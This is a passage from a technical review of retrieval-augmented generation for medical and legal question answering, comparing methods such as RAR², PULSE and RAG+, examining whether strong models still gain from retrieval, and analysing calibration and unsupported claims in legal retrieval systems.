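| MedQA | 57.8 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 64.9 | 76.4 |
| MedMCQA | 54.7 | 52.4 | 55.2 | 63.7 | 65.7 |
| Medical MMLU | 78.4 | 75.8 | 79.9 | 78.7 | 86.3 |
| GPQA | 43.8 | 42.9 | 51.4 | 50.5 | 56.2 |
| MedBullets | 39.3 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 57.1 |
| MedXpertQA | 13.3 | 14.2 | 16.4 | 17.6 | 21.0 |
| Average | 47.9 | 46.5 | 51.8 | 53.8 | 60.5 |

Without any training, searching with the model's reasoning gained an average of 7.3 points over plain retrieval and 5.9 over closed-book. The paper reports the gain over closed-book as 7.1, but the averages it uses don't match its six individual scores. The results also support the case for follow-up questions, since i-MedRAG gained 5.0 points over closed-book on MedQA when a different team tested it.

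Training added another 6.7 points, but Xu and colleagues didn't test the trained model without retrieval. It was trained on thousands of medical exam questions, which could have improved its closed-book answers too. This is plausible because HuatuoGPT-o1, another team's model of the same size trained for medical reasoning, averaged 54.2% closed-book in the same study, slightly more than the untrained version of RAR² with retrieval. The untrained version is therefore the only fair test of the new query.

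Kim and colleagues tested almost the same idea as a remedy for the search failures in their expert review. They used each model's closed-book response, including its reasoning and answer, as the query. If the first diagnosis is wrong, however, the search looks for evidence about the wrong disease. In one pediatric case, the model's initial reasoning favored parvovirus B19 infection, so the search found no evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne infection.

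### Filtering out irrelevant passages

The experts in that review had judged whether each retrieved passage contained a required fact. Kim and colleagues used the resulting 3,200 labeled pairs of questions and passages to train Llama-3.1-8B as a filter that answers only yes or no. The system retrieves 256 passages, applies the filter to each, and gives the answering model up to 32 that pass. If none pass, the model answers without retrieved passages.

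They tested the filter and the new query separately and together on 2,374 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA, medical MMLU, MedXpertQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table gives the average percent accuracy over the five sets, with the change from closed-book in parentheses.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 53.9 | 66.0 |
| Plain retrieval | 56.0 (+2.1) | 66.7 (+0.7) |
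| Filter only | 57.8 (+3.9) | 67.0 (+1.0) |
| Reasoning as query only | 58.7 (+4.8) | 68.4 (+2.4) |
| Both | 60.5 (+6.6) | 68.6 (+2.6) |

The new query helped both models more than the filter did, and it accounted for nearly all of the larger model's improvement. The filter alone gave the larger model no significant gain over closed-book answering, and adding it to the new query raised the average by only 0.2 points. The smaller model benefited more from the filter, perhaps because irrelevant passages mislead it more easily.

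Kim and colleagues tested the two changes together on nine models. The combination beat plain retrieval for all nine, by 0.4 to 4.5 points, and beat closed-book for seven. The other two, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B, had the highest closed-book scores, and each scored one point lower with the improved system.

Results on clinical cases were similar. On 1,278 multiple-choice cases published in JAMA journals, the improved system scored 4.0 to 5.3 points higher than plain retrieval for four models. It beat closed-book answering by 2.0 to 5.0 points for three of them, but not for GPT-5.4. Kim and colleagues also tested 2,019 real dermatology records without answer options. With the improved system, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B ranked a documented diagnosis first was 10.5 points higher than with closed-book answering, but plain retrieval alone raised it by 8.2 points.

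The remedies reduced the search and selection failures but came nowhere near eliminating them. Experts reviewed the first eight passages retrieved for 27 of the JAMA cases. The share of relevant passages rose from 41.7% under plain retrieval to 53.7%, and the share of required facts the passages covered rose from 33.6% to 41.1%. But the search still found nothing relevant in six cases, compared with five under plain retrieval, and 36.3% of the passages the model cited were irrelevant.

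The filter's F1 score against the experts' judgments was only 0.62, though GPT-4o without special training did worse, at 0.44. Deciding whether a passage contains a fact needed for a clinical answer seems hard even for a model that can often answer the question.

### Searching only when the model seems to be wrong

If irrelevant passages can turn right answers into wrong ones, a system could also reduce the harm by searching less often. *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding after each step of a model's reasoning whether to search.

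The method, PULSE, relies on the model's internal computation. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer turns the text into a new list of numbers. Let *h*ₗ be the list for one reasoning step at layer *l*, averaged over the step's tokens. For each pair of neighboring layers within a chosen range, PULSE calculates two ratios:

turn = angle between *h*ₗ and *h*ₗ₊₁ / angle between the first and last *h*

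jump = distance from *h*ₗ to *h*ₗ₊₁ / distance from the first to the last *h*

Zhao and colleagues found that these values fluctuated more when a step contained a factual error. They trained a small neural network to estimate the probability of an error from the values, using about 4,300 reasoning steps that a GPT model had labeled. If the estimate is above a threshold, the system searches with important words from the step, and the model rewrites the step with the retrieved text in its prompt. For Qwen2.5-7B on MedMCQA, the network flagged 86% of the wrong steps, but only half of the steps it flagged were wrong.

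The main comparison is with a system that searches at every step, because Zhao and colleagues didn't include one that searches only once, using the question as the query. The first two rows of the table show averages over four question sets: MedMCQA, JAMA cases, and the health and biology parts of MMLU-Pro. Accuracy is in percent, with the average number of searches per question in parentheses.

| Test | Source of passages | Closed-book | Search at every step | PULSE |
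|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four sets, Qwen2.5-7B | Written by GPT-5.1 | 59.3 | 69.3 (5.1) | 70.0 (2.7) |
| Four sets, Llama-3.1-8B | Written by GPT-5.1 | 57.4 | 70.0 (7.7) | 68.9 (2.2) |
| 500 JAMA cases | Medical textbooks | 51.4 | 45.4 (3.9) | 47.6 (2.3) |
| 600 MedQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B | Clinical reference articles | 61.7 | 61.3 (5.6) | 63.5 (1.0) |

With the GPT-5.1 passages, PULSE scored more than ten points higher than closed-book answering and roughly matched the system that searched at every step. The paper's headline figure of 72% fewer searches is the average for Llama, and the reduction for Qwen was 46%.

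The source of the passages makes the gains over closed-book hard to interpret. For each test question, Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 the question, the correct answer and a model's chain of reasoning, and asked it to write the facts needed for each step. They then removed or rewrote statements that revealed the answer, but the collection still contained facts selected for the test questions. The MedMCQA collection had 1,503 statements for 300 questions, or about five each. Retrieving from it is closer to a gold condition than to searching an ordinary corpus, which probably explains much of PULSE's 24.7-point gain on MedMCQA with Qwen.

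With independent sources, the gain mostly disappeared. On JAMA cases with textbooks, PULSE scored 3.8 points below closed-book, though it lowered accuracy less than searching at every step did. On MedQA with clinical reference articles, it gained 1.8 points, which is 11 questions out of 600 and could be chance. It averaged about one search per question there and did not search at all for 38% of the questions. PULSE may therefore be a good way to avoid unnecessary searches, but the evidence that it raises accuracy with a realistic corpus is weak.

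Zhao and colleagues also applied the network, trained only on medical reasoning, to 1,101 law questions from MMLU-Pro. Accuracy was 28.5% closed-book, 40.0% with searching at every step, and 42.2% with PULSE. This suggests that the internal signs of an error are not specific to medicine. If the passages came from the same kind of tailored collection, the size of the gain may again depend on them.

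PULSE needs access to the model's internal values, so users can't add it to a commercial model that returns only text.

### Showing how a rule applies

A model may also find the right rule and misapply it. *RAG+* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this by pairing each passage in the corpus with an example of its use. A definition might be paired with a short question that tests understanding of it, while a method is paired with a worked solution and a criminal statute with a case and its ruling. A language model wrote the legal and medical examples in advance. When the system retrieves a passage, it adds the matching example to the prompt.

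In the legal test, which was not an exam, the models predicted sentences in Chinese criminal cases, retrieving from China's criminal statutes. The medical test was MedQA. Wang and colleagues added examples to several kinds of retrieval, including one in which the answering model first reranks the passages and keeps the best three. These are the accuracies for the two largest models, in percent.

| Test | Model | Closed-book | Plain retrieval | Plain, with examples | Reranked | Reranked, with examples |
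|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing | Qwen2.5-72B | 73.0 | 76.5 | 83.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Sentencing | Llama 3.3 70B | 51.5 | 70.5 | 76.0 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| MedQA | Qwen2.5-72B | 73.8 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| MedQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 78.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 85.6 |

The paper's introduction highlights two improvements that start from different baselines. Qwen's rise from 76.5% to 87.5% on sentencing compares plain retrieval with retrieval that adds both reranking and examples. The examples added 6.5 points to plain retrieval and 10.0 to reranked retrieval, and the full system gained 14.5 points over the closed-book score. Llama's rise on MedQA starts from its closed-book score of 78.2% and ends at 86.5% in the text but 85.6% in the results table. By the table's figure, the gain is 7.4 points, of which reranked retrieval accounts for 2.8 and the examples for 4.6.

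Most of the other gains were smaller. Averaged over all seven models on each test, adding examples to plain retrieval raised accuracy by 3.3 points on sentencing and 1.1 on MedQA. The sentencing scores are all multiples of 0.5%, which suggests a test of only 200 cases. A difference of a few points for one model could therefore easily be chance.

Examples may help more with sentencing because a statute often allows a range of sentences, and a worked case can show where particular facts fall within it. Many medical passages describe a disease or a structure, and a comprehension question about such a passage adds less. Wang and colleagues also used MedQA to generate the medical examples. If they used any of the test questions, part of the gain on that exam would be leakage.

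### Would more computation help as much without retrieval?

Every method here except the basic form of RAG+ makes the model do extra work on each question. If i-MedRAG uses *m* rounds with *n* queries in each, it calls the model once per round to write the queries, once per query to answer it, and once at the end:

calls = *m*(*n* + 1) + 1

The cisplatin example, with four rounds of one query each, takes nine calls. The table shows how many calls each method takes per question.

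| Method | Model calls | Searches |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 1 | 0 |
| Plain retrieval | 1 | 1 |
| Legal issue and rule as query, one passage | 2 | 1 |
| i-MedRAG, four rounds of one query | 9 | 4 |
| RAR² | 2 | 1 |
| Reasoning as query, with filter | 2, plus 256 by the filter | 1 |
| PULSE | 1, plus a rewrite of each flagged step | 1 to 3 on average |
| RAG+ without reranking | 1 | 1 |

The filter answers each call with a single word, but if a passage has about 200 tokens, the filter still has to process more than 50,000 tokens for each exam question. RAG+ instead requires a model to write an example for each passage in the corpus, and it makes prompts longer.

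Extra computation can also raise a closed-book score, as step-by-step reasoning did for the medical model that Sultana and colleagues tested. A gain over a single closed-book answer therefore doesn't show that the retrieved documents caused the improvement.

None of the medical experiments on i-MedRAG, RAR², filtering, PULSE or MedVRAG's multi-round system included a closed-book model with the same number of calls. The comparison for i-MedRAG does include two closed-book methods that call GPT-3.5 several times. One takes the most common of several sampled answers and scored 61.3% on MedQA, and the other has several copies of the model discuss the question and scored 64.1%. But these results come from another team's experiments, and both are lower than the 65.0% that Xiong and colleagues got from a single closed-book call, so differences in prompts or model versions probably matter more than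 the number of calls.

A fair test of i-MedRAG could have the model write the same kind of follow-up questions but answer them from memory. For a system that reasons before searching, the model could reread its own reasoning and answer again without passages. Any remaining advantage for the system with retrieval would come from the documents.

Zheng and colleagues came closest to such a test in law when they gave the answering model only a rule written by GPT-3.5. This took two model calls, the same number as retrieval with the expanded query, but no corpus. On the bar questions, the corpus didn't help Llama 3 8B either, which scored 42.7% with the rule and 42.5% with the best dense retriever's passage. GPT-4o-mini scored two to three points higher with the retrieved passage than with the rule on both sets of questions. The comparison isn't purely closed-book, because the rule came from a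 different model and may have given Llama knowledge it lacked.

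## Do the strongest models still gain from retrieval?

The strongest models have little left to gain on standard medical exams. In tests of recent models, retrieval raised or lowered scores by about a point. Legal questions leave more room for improvement. In a November 2026 test on Thai court cases, 27 of 33 models scored higher with a search tool than without one.

### How many points are left?

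In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal (*From Small to Large*) tested 14 models on medical questions without retrieval. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus tied for the best MedQA score, 94.66%, or 1,205 of 1,273 questions. GPT-4 scored 86.1% in 2023, and the usual figure for human experts is 87%. The 14 models didn't include Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so the best score available by the end of 2026 may be higher.

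Retrieval could therefore add at most 5.3 points, if it fixed all 68 wrong answers and broke none of the right ones. By the formula for fixes and breaks, a score rises only if the fix rate is more than *a* / (1 − *a*) times the break rate, where *a* is closed-book accuracy. The table gives the fix rate needed to keep the score unchanged.

| Exam | Closed-book accuracy | Most retrieval could add | Fix rate needed if 1% of right answers break | If 3% break |
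|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 94.7% | 5.3 points | 18% | 53% |
| MedBullets | 89.1% | 10.9 points | 8% | 25% |
| MedMCQA | 83.8% | 16.2 points | 5% | 16% |
| US bar exam | 76.0% | 24.0 points | 3% | 10% |

The medical figures are the best scores in the September tests. The bar exam figure is Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on 100 questions, and newer models probably have less room to improve than it did.

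Retrieval must turn a smaller share of right answers wrong as models improve. In Buskila's experiment, it corrected 23% of a four-billion-parameter model's wrong answers but turned 25% of its right answers wrong. At those rates, a model that scored 94.66% without retrieval would lose 22 points with it. GPT-5.4 lost only about one point on the medical exams that Kim and colleagues used, so retrieval must have turned a much smaller share of its right answers wrong.

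The gains that remain are also hard to detect on MedQA. If retrieval corrected 20 answers and made 10 others wrong, the score would rise by 0.8 points, which could easily be chance. Some of the remaining errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which retrieving a correct passage can't fix. The twelve models in the main comparison all missed the same 107 of 3,076 questions.

Retrieval has more room to help on harder question formats. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the answer options, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 90% to about 66%, an estimate based on its reported cost per correct answer. Part of the drop is probably artificial, because a question like "Which of these statements is false?" makes no sense without the statements. But at 66% accuracy, retrieval produces a net gain if the share of wrong answers it corrects is only a little over twice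 the share of right answers it spoils. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) describes leading models as near the ceiling on MedQA, but mentions ten-option specialist-board questions where top scores are as low as 46% on the harder subset.

Models score further below the maximum on legal tests. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) compared ten large models on LegalBench, a collection of American legal reasoning tasks, where they scored from 76.8% to 84.3%. *TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and 12 other models closed-book on Taiwanese law exams. The best models reached the pass mark for lawyers but not the one for judges and prosecutors.

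### Clinical products against general models

A 2026 comparison in *Nature Medicine* tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 against OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for doctors that combine a language model with medical sources. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, a summary by a medical practice, the general models won on all three tests: 500 MedQA questions; 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how well responses meet clinicians' standards; and 100 questions that doctors had asked in their work. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to the doctors' questions without knowing which system had produced them. The two products did about as well as the AI summaries in Google Search. These results do not necessarily show that strong models are better off without retrieval.

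This comparison is useful to a hospital choosing a product, but it doesn't measure the effect of retrieval. The companies don't disclose which language models they use or how they trained them, so the products could differ from GPT-5.2 in their underlying model, instructions and style of answer as well as in their access to documents. If retrieval raised a product's score from 88% closed-book to 91%, the product would still score below a general model that reached 95%. Isolating the effect would require switching off the product's search or giving GPT-5.2 the same documents.

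The doctors' questions may also have favored the general models, because doctors had originally asked a general-purpose model those questions. Doctors might ask a medical search product different questions.

Differences between models can easily be larger than the gain from retrieval. On the German law cases, Zubaer and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 47.9 when given the cited statutes, while Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 with no documents. Claude Opus 5 ran inside a program with its own instructions, which may explain part of its lead, but probably not most of the 28-point gap.

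### Does a larger model gain more or less?

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether the strongest models still gain from retrieval. Li and Zhu tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on MedQA and PubMedQA, and found that the benefit of retrieval grew slightly with size. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (Yeginbergen, Oronoz and Agerri) reports the greatest benefit from web search, 8.2%, for models below 30 billion parameters, and an average loss of 2.4% from retrieved evidence for models of 70 billion or more.

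Both studies tested Qwen2.5-72B, and its scores with and without retrieval were close. Retrieval raised its score by 1.3 points on MedQA in one study and lowered it by 1.6 points, or two questions out of 125, on English questions in the other.

The second study used the Spanish specialist-training exam from MedExpQA in four widely used languages (English, Spanish, French and Italian) and two for which models have much less training text (Basque and Kazakh). Each model answered with and without ten documents from an English web search. The table shows the average of the published scores, in percent, for each group of languages.

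| Model | Four languages, closed-book | Change with search | Basque and Kazakh, closed-book | Change with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | +14.0 | 36.8 | +16.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.8 | +11.6 | 50.0 | +15.6 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.2 | +9.4 | 58.0 | +16.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.8 | +4.0 | 65.2 | +10.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76.6 | +1.0 | 61.2 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.6 | +2.0 | 72.0 | +1.2 |
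| Qwen2.5 72B | 81.6 | +0.2 | 55.6 | +12.0 |

A model's starting score explains these gains better than its size does. Qwen2.5-72B gained 12 points in Basque and Kazakh, which it handles badly, and almost nothing in the other four languages, which it handles well. Llama 3.1 70B is about the same size but handles Basque and Kazakh better, and it gained only 1.2 points in them. In the other four languages, the medically trained MedGemma started 3.6 points above Gemma and gained less than half as much. The reported loss for the largest models doesn't appear in these results either. Averaged over all six languages, Llama 3.1 70B gained 1.7 points from English web search and Qwen2.5-72B gained 4.1.

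With 125 questions, a single score has a standard error of about four points, and translating the same questions doesn't add independent evidence. The paper reports *p* < 0.001 for every comparison with the baseline, which can't be right, because Llama 3.1 70B had the same score in Kazakh with and without web search.

The small models also had help from a large one. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the search queries for every model, so Llama 3.1 8B received documents found with a much stronger model's queries. In another condition, the documents were answers that language models had written to the same queries from memory. These raised the 8B model's average over six languages by 15.6 points, slightly more than the 14.7 points from web documents. Much of the small models' apparent gain from retrieval may therefore come from a larger model's knowledge.

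The trend Li and Zhu found is compatible with this. Their largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, scored unusually low on MedQA without retrieval, which left many errors for retrieval to fix. Their other test set, PubMedQA, tests how well a model reads an abstract, which larger models do better. Among their commercial models, GPT-3.5 gained 5.8 points on MedQA, while the stronger GPT-4o gained 2.8.

A more capable model makes better use of a retrieved passage but has fewer errors for the passage to correct, and these effects seem to work against each other. Parameter count is a poor guide to either. In the September 2026 tests, Qwen 3.5 9B scored 91.9% on MedQA, ahead of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, and 24 points ahead of Llama 3.1 8B. Large gains from retrieval in small 2024 models are therefore weak evidence of how much small 2026 models would gain.

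### The same model with search on and off

In medicine, the experiments that tested a strong model with and without retrieval have found that retrieval changes scores on exam questions by only about a point. Scores fell for GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B and rose for DeepSeek R1.

Strong models' remaining errors are probably on hard questions, so it matters whether retrieval can fix them. *Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, on 862 medical questions that fewer than half of an earlier group of models had answered correctly. Retrieving passages at the start raised accuracy only from 23.4% to 23.7%.

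The paper's own method searches only after the model has reasoned about the question. A second copy of the model looks for a specific gap in that reasoning, such as a missing diagnosis. Another component then decides whether a search could fill the gap and writes a narrow query. Accuracy with this method was 26.3%.

Riccio and colleagues also tried a live web search on 100 of the MedQA questions. GPT-4o-mini scored 36% without search, 41% with a search at the start and 47% with a search after the challenger found a gap. The timing seems to matter, but the sample is small. A Claude Haiku model also ran the searches, so some of the gain could come from Claude's own medical knowledge. The method needs more model calls than answering directly.

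A fairer comparison keeps the challenger in both conditions. On the 862 questions, a panel of several GPT-4o-mini copies scored 20.3% with the challenger alone and 26.3% when it could also trigger a search. Retrieval therefore helped beyond the extra reasoning, though about three-quarters of the answers were still wrong. None of these results show how much a frontier model would gain from retrieval.

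In law, *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) is a much larger test of current models, with 1,670 cases drawn from the decisions of three Thai courts. A model receives the facts and the date of the decision, and must give a verdict, its reasons and the sections of law that apply. Three other models grade the answer from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme, which allows at most 4 points if the verdict is wrong.

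The researchers ran 33 models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, on 500 unpublished cases. Twenty-seven models scored higher with a tool for searching Thai statutes than from memory, and six scored lower. The best score with the tool was 7.78. Full results for 13 open models on all 1,670 cases show where the losses occur. The table lists six of these 13 models and includes a gold condition, in which the model receives the sections that the court relied on.

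| Model | From memory | With search tool | Court's sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.34 | 4.94 | 5.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.68 | 4.55 | 5.11 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 3.42 | 3.71 | 4.79 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 2.08 | 3.31 | 4.27 |
| Typhoon-S 8B | 1.73 | 1.56 | 2.79 |
| OpenThai 2.0 Legal 30B | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.95 |

Five of the 13 models lost points with the search tool: OpenThai 2.0 Legal and four Thai models with eight billion parameters each. All five improved when they received the right sections directly, so their problem was searching. Akarajaradwong and colleagues note that weaker models rarely use the tool. Muse Glimmer, which searches often, gained two-thirds as much from the tool as from receiving the court's sections.

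Since only six of the 33 models lost, at least seven of the 13 proprietary ones gained. If the five weak open models were among the six, as seems likely, at least 12 proprietary models gained. This is the best evidence that frontier models can still benefit from retrieval, though the tool also lets a model work in several steps, an opportunity the closed-book models didn't have. Thai statutes are also less familiar to most models than American law, and even the best of the 13 open models could name few of the right sections from memory.

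### Exam questions in the training data

MedQA has been public since 2020, so its questions may be in models' training data, which would reduce the measured benefit of retrieval. Suppose retrieval raises accuracy by four points on new questions and doesn't change it on memorized ones. If a model has memorized half the exam, the measured gain is two points, which understates the benefit for a new patient's case.

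Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for signs of this by showing each model only the answer options and asking it to reconstruct the question. Another model judged whether the reconstruction matched the original. Qwen 3.7 Plus succeeded on 26.8% of the questions and GPT-5.6 Luna on 25.9%. Across the twelve main models, accuracy was 7.4 points higher on questions a model could reconstruct than on those it couldn't. The difference was 14.5 points when the models answered without seeing the options.

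If memory caused the whole 7.4-point difference, it would raise the average score of a model that can reconstruct 27% of the questions by about

0.27 × 7.4 ≈ 2 points

That is small compared with the total score but large compared with the 5.3 points left on MedQA. The estimate could be too high, because a model can sometimes reconstruct a question from distinctive options without having seen it, and easy questions may be easier both to reconstruct and to answer. It could also be too low, because a model may have seen many questions that it can't reconstruct.

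Unpublished questions avoid the problem, and tests on them haven't so far shown a large benefit from retrieval. The German law cases are private, and retrieval added little on them. Zubaer and colleagues found no sign that models had memorized the solutions. The longest run of words that a model's essay shared with its own reference solution was typically seven words long, compared with five for the solutions to other cases.

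Exams held after a model's training offer another way to check whether memory of old questions hides the benefit of retrieval. On the Japanese bar exam, Qwen3.8-27B gained less from retrieval on the 2026 questions than on the 2024 ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if it did. However, the exams may differ in difficulty, and scores varied considerably between runs.

### Law that has changed

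Retrieval should have its clearest advantage when the law has changed since a model was trained, because better reasoning can't supply a rule that didn't exist then. Models may also keep applying the old rule. *TW-LegalBench* describes LawShift, a test based on amendments to Chinese criminal law, in which leading models relied on outdated concepts from their training data.

A corpus helps only if it contains the right version of the law. One Thai case concerns a woman who died in or before 2014 without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The court rejected her claim because the section then in force didn't include siblings among the heirs. The legislature added them in 2015. A model given today's text awards the money to the sister, while the same model gets the case right with the old text.

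Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured this effect by giving 13 models the correct sections in either the current version or the one in force at the time. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points on cases with amended law and by 0.79 on cases with repealed law, for which there was often no current text to supply. The whole loss on amended law came from the 428 cases in which the rule itself had changed. The version made no difference in the other 331, where only the wording had changed.

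Search can also return law that wasn't in force on the date of the decision. When the tool returned only law in force on that date, scores were 0.11 points higher on amended law and 0.47 points higher on repealed law than when it searched today's statutes. Muse Glimmer gained 1.51 points on repealed law. Checking the section number wouldn't have caught the error on amended law, because the number is usually the same in both versions.

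These cases mostly test how models apply old law, but lawyers more often need a rule newer than the model. To test directly whether retrieval helps with newer rules, researchers could run the same model with and without an up-to-date corpus on questions whose answers changed after its training ended.

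## Does retrieval make answers more reliable as well as more accurate?

Retrieval can make answers more reliable when the search finds the right passages, but it often makes them less reliable when the search fails. In the German guideline experiment, where the search rarely failed, the share of answers with a false claim fell from 42% to 4% with retrieval. In the expert review by Kim and colleagues, where most passages were irrelevant, slightly more answers contained false statements with retrieval than without. Experiments that deliberately vary the passages help explain the difference, because they show that models tend to follow the text they receive and that their confidence often doesn't fall when that text is useless.

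### Does confidence still match accuracy?

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into groups by confidence and find the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

error = Σ (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 26 (65%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 and 5 points. Weighted by each group's share of the answers, they give an error of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5, or 8 points. The model is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, but both gaps add to the error.

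Ozaki, Kato and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used a variant called adaptive calibration error, which puts the same number of answers in each group. They tested nine models from 2023 and 2024 on 2,206 MedMCQA questions and 1,000 PubMedQA questions, using prompts based on MIRAGE's. Each model answered without reasoning first, and the probability of the option it chose was taken as its confidence.

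The researchers chose the passages themselves instead of running a search. A relevant passage was the explanation that comes with the question, and irrelevant passages came from unrelated questions. The table shows results on MedMCQA with either one relevant passage or three irrelevant ones placed before the question. The average confidence is calculated from the published averages for right and wrong answers.

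| Model | Passages | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | None | 38.3% | 40% | 2.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | Relevant | 72.6% | 50% | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | Irrelevant | 32.1% | 39% | 7.2 |
| Phi-3.5 | None | 51.5% | 57% | 5.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | Relevant | 86.1% | 96% | 9.8 |
| Phi-3.5 | Irrelevant | 51.8% | 85% | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 60.5% | 63% | 4.0 |
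| Qwen2.5-72B | Relevant | 90.0% | 81% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Irrelevant | 45.7% | 66% | 20.4 |

Relevant passages raised accuracy by 29 to 35 points, but they also increased the calibration error of all three models. Phi-3.5 became overconfident, while Llama 2 and Qwen2.5-72B became underconfident because their accuracy rose faster than their confidence. Underconfidence is fairly harmless, since it leads users to double-check answers that are right.

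Irrelevant passages caused the more dangerous kind of error, in which a model is confident but wrong. Phi-3.5's accuracy barely changed, but its average confidence on wrong answers rose from 51% to 80%. A hospital that used confidence to decide which answers a doctor should check would therefore miss more of Phi-3.5's mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell 15 points while its average confidence rose slightly.

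Ozaki and colleagues write that relevant passages improved calibration for the Phi and Qwen models, but of these models only Qwen2.5-14B improved on MedMCQA, where its calibration error fell from 12.1 to 8.6. On PubMedQA, Qwen2.5-14B and Phi-3.5 improved, but Qwen2.5-72B again did not.

A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, either. Llama 3.1 70B's calibration error on MedMCQA fell from 19.6 to about 11.5 when it received passages, but its accuracy also fell, from 59% to 21%. Its accuracy was almost identical with relevant and irrelevant passages, so it probably chose the same option nearly every time.

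These results may not apply to newer models that reason before answering. A real search would also return fewer obviously irrelevant passages and more that are related to the question but don't help answer it, and these tend to mislead models more.

### How often do legal systems make unsupported claims?

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, measured grounding in eight retrieval systems. The questions came from ClaimRAG-LAW, a benchmark the same researchers present in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). It has 149 questions in English about the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and a legal expert checked them.

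Each system combined one of two retrievers, BM25 or the dense retriever E5, with one of four language models. The model received ten passages of up to 600 tokens. Software then split its answer into claims, or single factual statements, and compared each one with the reference answer and the passages. A claim that neither supported counted as a hallucination. The table shows the share of answers with at least one hallucination and, in parentheses, the average share of claims that were hallucinations.

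| System | GDPR | Civil code |
|---|---|---|
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5% (4.6%) | 45.8% (17.9%) |
| BM25, Mixtral 8×7B | 20.1% (3.4%) | 41.1% (16.4%) |
| BM25, GPT-4o | 30.9% (2.9%) | 15.5% (4.1%) |
| BM25, GPT-5 | 20.1% (1.5%) | 8.3% (1.2%) |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% (9.5%) | 32.1% (11.2%) |
| E5, Mixtral 8×7B | 21.5% (4.7%) | 13.7% (4.7%) |
| E5, GPT-4o | 20.1% (3.0%) | 9.5% (3.3%) |
| E5, GPT-5 | 36.2% (5.6%) | 22.0% (4.9%) |

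The two rates differ so much because one bad claim is enough to spoil an answer. GPT-5 with BM25 made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR, and 1.5% of them were unsupported. If each claim had the same independent chance of being unsupported, the share of answers with at least one would be

1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24%

The actual share was 20%. A detailed answer can therefore be quite likely to contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. Most of the affected answers had only one unsupported claim, but one from GPT-5 with E5 had nine.

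The experiment had no closed-book condition, so it shows that retrieval doesn't eliminate unsupported claims but not whether it reduces them.

Das and colleagues repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions written by another legal expert. Between 4% and 42% of answers contained an unsupported claim. GPT-5 with BM25 had done best on the original questions, but on the new ones GPT-4o had a lower rate than GPT-5 with both retrievers and on both laws. The choice of questions can therefore change which system looks safest.

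On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems had their highest rate of unsupported answers when the question had a false premise. One such question asks how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when it has no such requirement. On the civil code questions, only two of the six systems had their highest rate on false-premise questions.

The study also reports stricter rates that count only claims the evidence contradicts, but these are unreliable. Some are higher than the ordinary rates, which shouldn't be possible if contradicted claims are a subset of unsupported ones. When the researchers tested the claim-checking software against the expert's labels, it found only one of the seven real contradictions about the GDPR, and fewer than 3% of the contradictions it reported were real.

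### How can a grounded answer be wrong?

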